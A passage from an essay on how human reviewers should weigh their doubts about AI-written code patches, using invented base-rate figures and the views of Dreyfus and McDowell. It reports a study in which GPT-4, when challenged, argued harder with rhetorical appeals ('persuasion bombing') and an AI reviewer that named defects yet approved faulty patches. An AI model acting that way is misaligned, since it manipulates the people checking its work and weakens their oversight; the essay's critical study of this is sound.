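None of these studies measured how often an experienced reviewer is right when an AI patch looks wrong to her. Invented figures can still show what her colleagues would gain by asking for her reasons. Suppose that 5% of the AI system's patches are faulty, and that the programmer flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 patches, 500 are faulty and she flags 450 of them. The other 9,500 are sound and she flags 950 of those. The chance that a patch is faulty, given that she has flagged it, is

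450 / (450 + 950) = 0.32.

She is nine times as likely to flag a faulty patch as a sound one, but two in three of her flags are wrong because there are far more sound patches than faulty ones.

Suppose she then tries to name the fault, and a colleague's check confirms it in 80% of her correct flags and 8% of her mistaken ones. The check can wrongly confirm a fault in a sound patch because the behaviour she describes may be real but harmless. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI models that review patches, found that most of the models' false alarms were about real but harmless behaviour that the official fix shared.

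| | Faulty patches | Sound patches | Chance that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Fault confirmed | 360 | 76 | 83% |
| Fault not confirmed | 90 | 874 | 9% |

Every row involves the same programmer, with the same experience and record. If her colleagues go only by how much they trust her, they have to treat all 1,400 flags alike, and they will trust some of them too little and the rest too much. They can tell the flags apart by checking the fault.

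Her record also depends on how often the AI system's patches are faulty. If the system improves until only 1% of them are, her flags will be right about 8% of the time, even though she is as good at spotting faults as before. Flags with a confirmed fault would still be right nearly half the time. So as the AI improves, a bare verdict becomes less useful to her colleagues and they need her reasons more.

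The 83% is another track record, this time for confirmed flags in general, and not an assessment of her verdict on this patch. Her colleague assesses that verdict when he looks at the code. If he runs the program and it charges a customer twice, he knows the patch is faulty without needing the 83% or her record.

Dreyfus could accept all of these figures. He would say that her intuition caught the 450 faulty patches and that she found words for what was wrong with most of them afterwards. He would also point to the 90 faulty patches in the bottom row. A team that ignores every flag without a confirmed fault will accept all 90, just as the court in the Dreyfus brothers' example ignores a ballistics expert who can't explain himself. This complaint is fair, because a patch with an unconfirmed flag is still almost twice as likely to be faulty as patches in general. For a program that handles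 payments, it may be worth looking at all 964 patches again to find the 90.

McDowell would object that the first calculation treats the programmer as an instrument, like Sellars's thermometer, that responds more often to faulty code. But when she flags a patch, she is claiming that something is wrong with it, and it is natural to ask what supports her claim. If the fault she names turns out not to exist, she has lost a reason for her verdict and should hold it less firmly, and the fall from 32% to 9% shows by how much. McDowell would add that the fault was probably part of what she saw when the patch first looked wrong. The figures can't support this further point, because they would be the same if she had felt uneasy each time without knowing why and found the fault an hour later.

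A reviewer can also have a good reason to reject a patch and still accept it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the Haiku model accepted 28 faulty patches at high effort, although its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. It may have treated those defects as outside what the patches had to handle. Someone who read only the verdicts would have missed all 16. If people do this too, the programmer's colleagues should ask what she noticed in the patches she approves as well as in those she flags.

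### When the AI argues back

So far the programmer has had to convince only her colleagues. She may also tell the AI system that its patch looks wrong. It can answer at length within seconds, and she can't yet say what is bothering her, so it is bound to have more to say than she does.

In one study, 244 management consultants used GPT-4 to work on a business problem. When they challenged its analysis, GPT-4 tended to argue harder instead of reconsidering, appealing to its credibility, to logic and to their emotions, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The publisher's summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, from MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that GPT-4 sometimes overwhelmed people with data and analyses they hadn't asked for. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, as concluding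 that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". "Human-in-the-loop" here means having a person check what an AI system produces.

That goes too far. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor, and nobody would call that manipulation. If there was no correct answer, the study can't show that GPT-4 persuaded people to abandon correct verdicts. It still shows that when a consultant asks the model to check its own work, the model may defend that work instead.

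The invented figures help to show that listening to such a speech is worthwhile only if it persuades the programmer more often when she is wrong than when she is right. Suppose the AI system answers all 1,400 of her flags and persuades her to withdraw half of the correct ones and half of the mistaken ones. Her remaining flags are still right 32% of the time, so she has learned nothing from the argument, and 225 faulty patches that she had caught now go through. Suppose instead that it persuades her to withdraw 60% of her mistaken flags but only 10% of her correct ones. Then 52% of the remaining flags are right, and 45 faulty patches that she had caught go through. She can't tell from how persuasive the replies are whether they move her more often when she is wrong.

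Fluent explanations can do harm even when no one is arguing. In the experiment with assertions, Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers were more confident but no more accurate when an assertion had a comment that left out part of what the assertion did than when it had no comment. Comments that described the assertion exactly didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

The programmer could decide never to let an AI system talk her out of a verdict, but the same rule would have led people to reject Astra's correct physics answers and the mathematicians to keep their 11 faulty translations. In both cases, people found out that the AI was right by checking something definite.

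She can ask for the same from the AI system that wrote the patch. Suppose it replies that the card company discards repeated requests because each payment has a unique number. Her colleague gave the same reason, and it is just as good coming from a machine, if it is true. She can check the card company's documentation, or send the same request twice to a test account and count the charges. If the reply is instead that the patch follows best practice and that experienced engineers would approve of it, she has nothing to check and no reason to change her mind.

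Dreyfus would warn her that the reply answers only the worry she managed to express, which may not be what made her uneasy, so she should notice whether the patch still looks wrong to her after she accepts the point. McDowell would agree that she needn't accept an argument just because she can't answer it yet, but he would expect her to keep looking for what is wrong and to admit it if she finds nothing.
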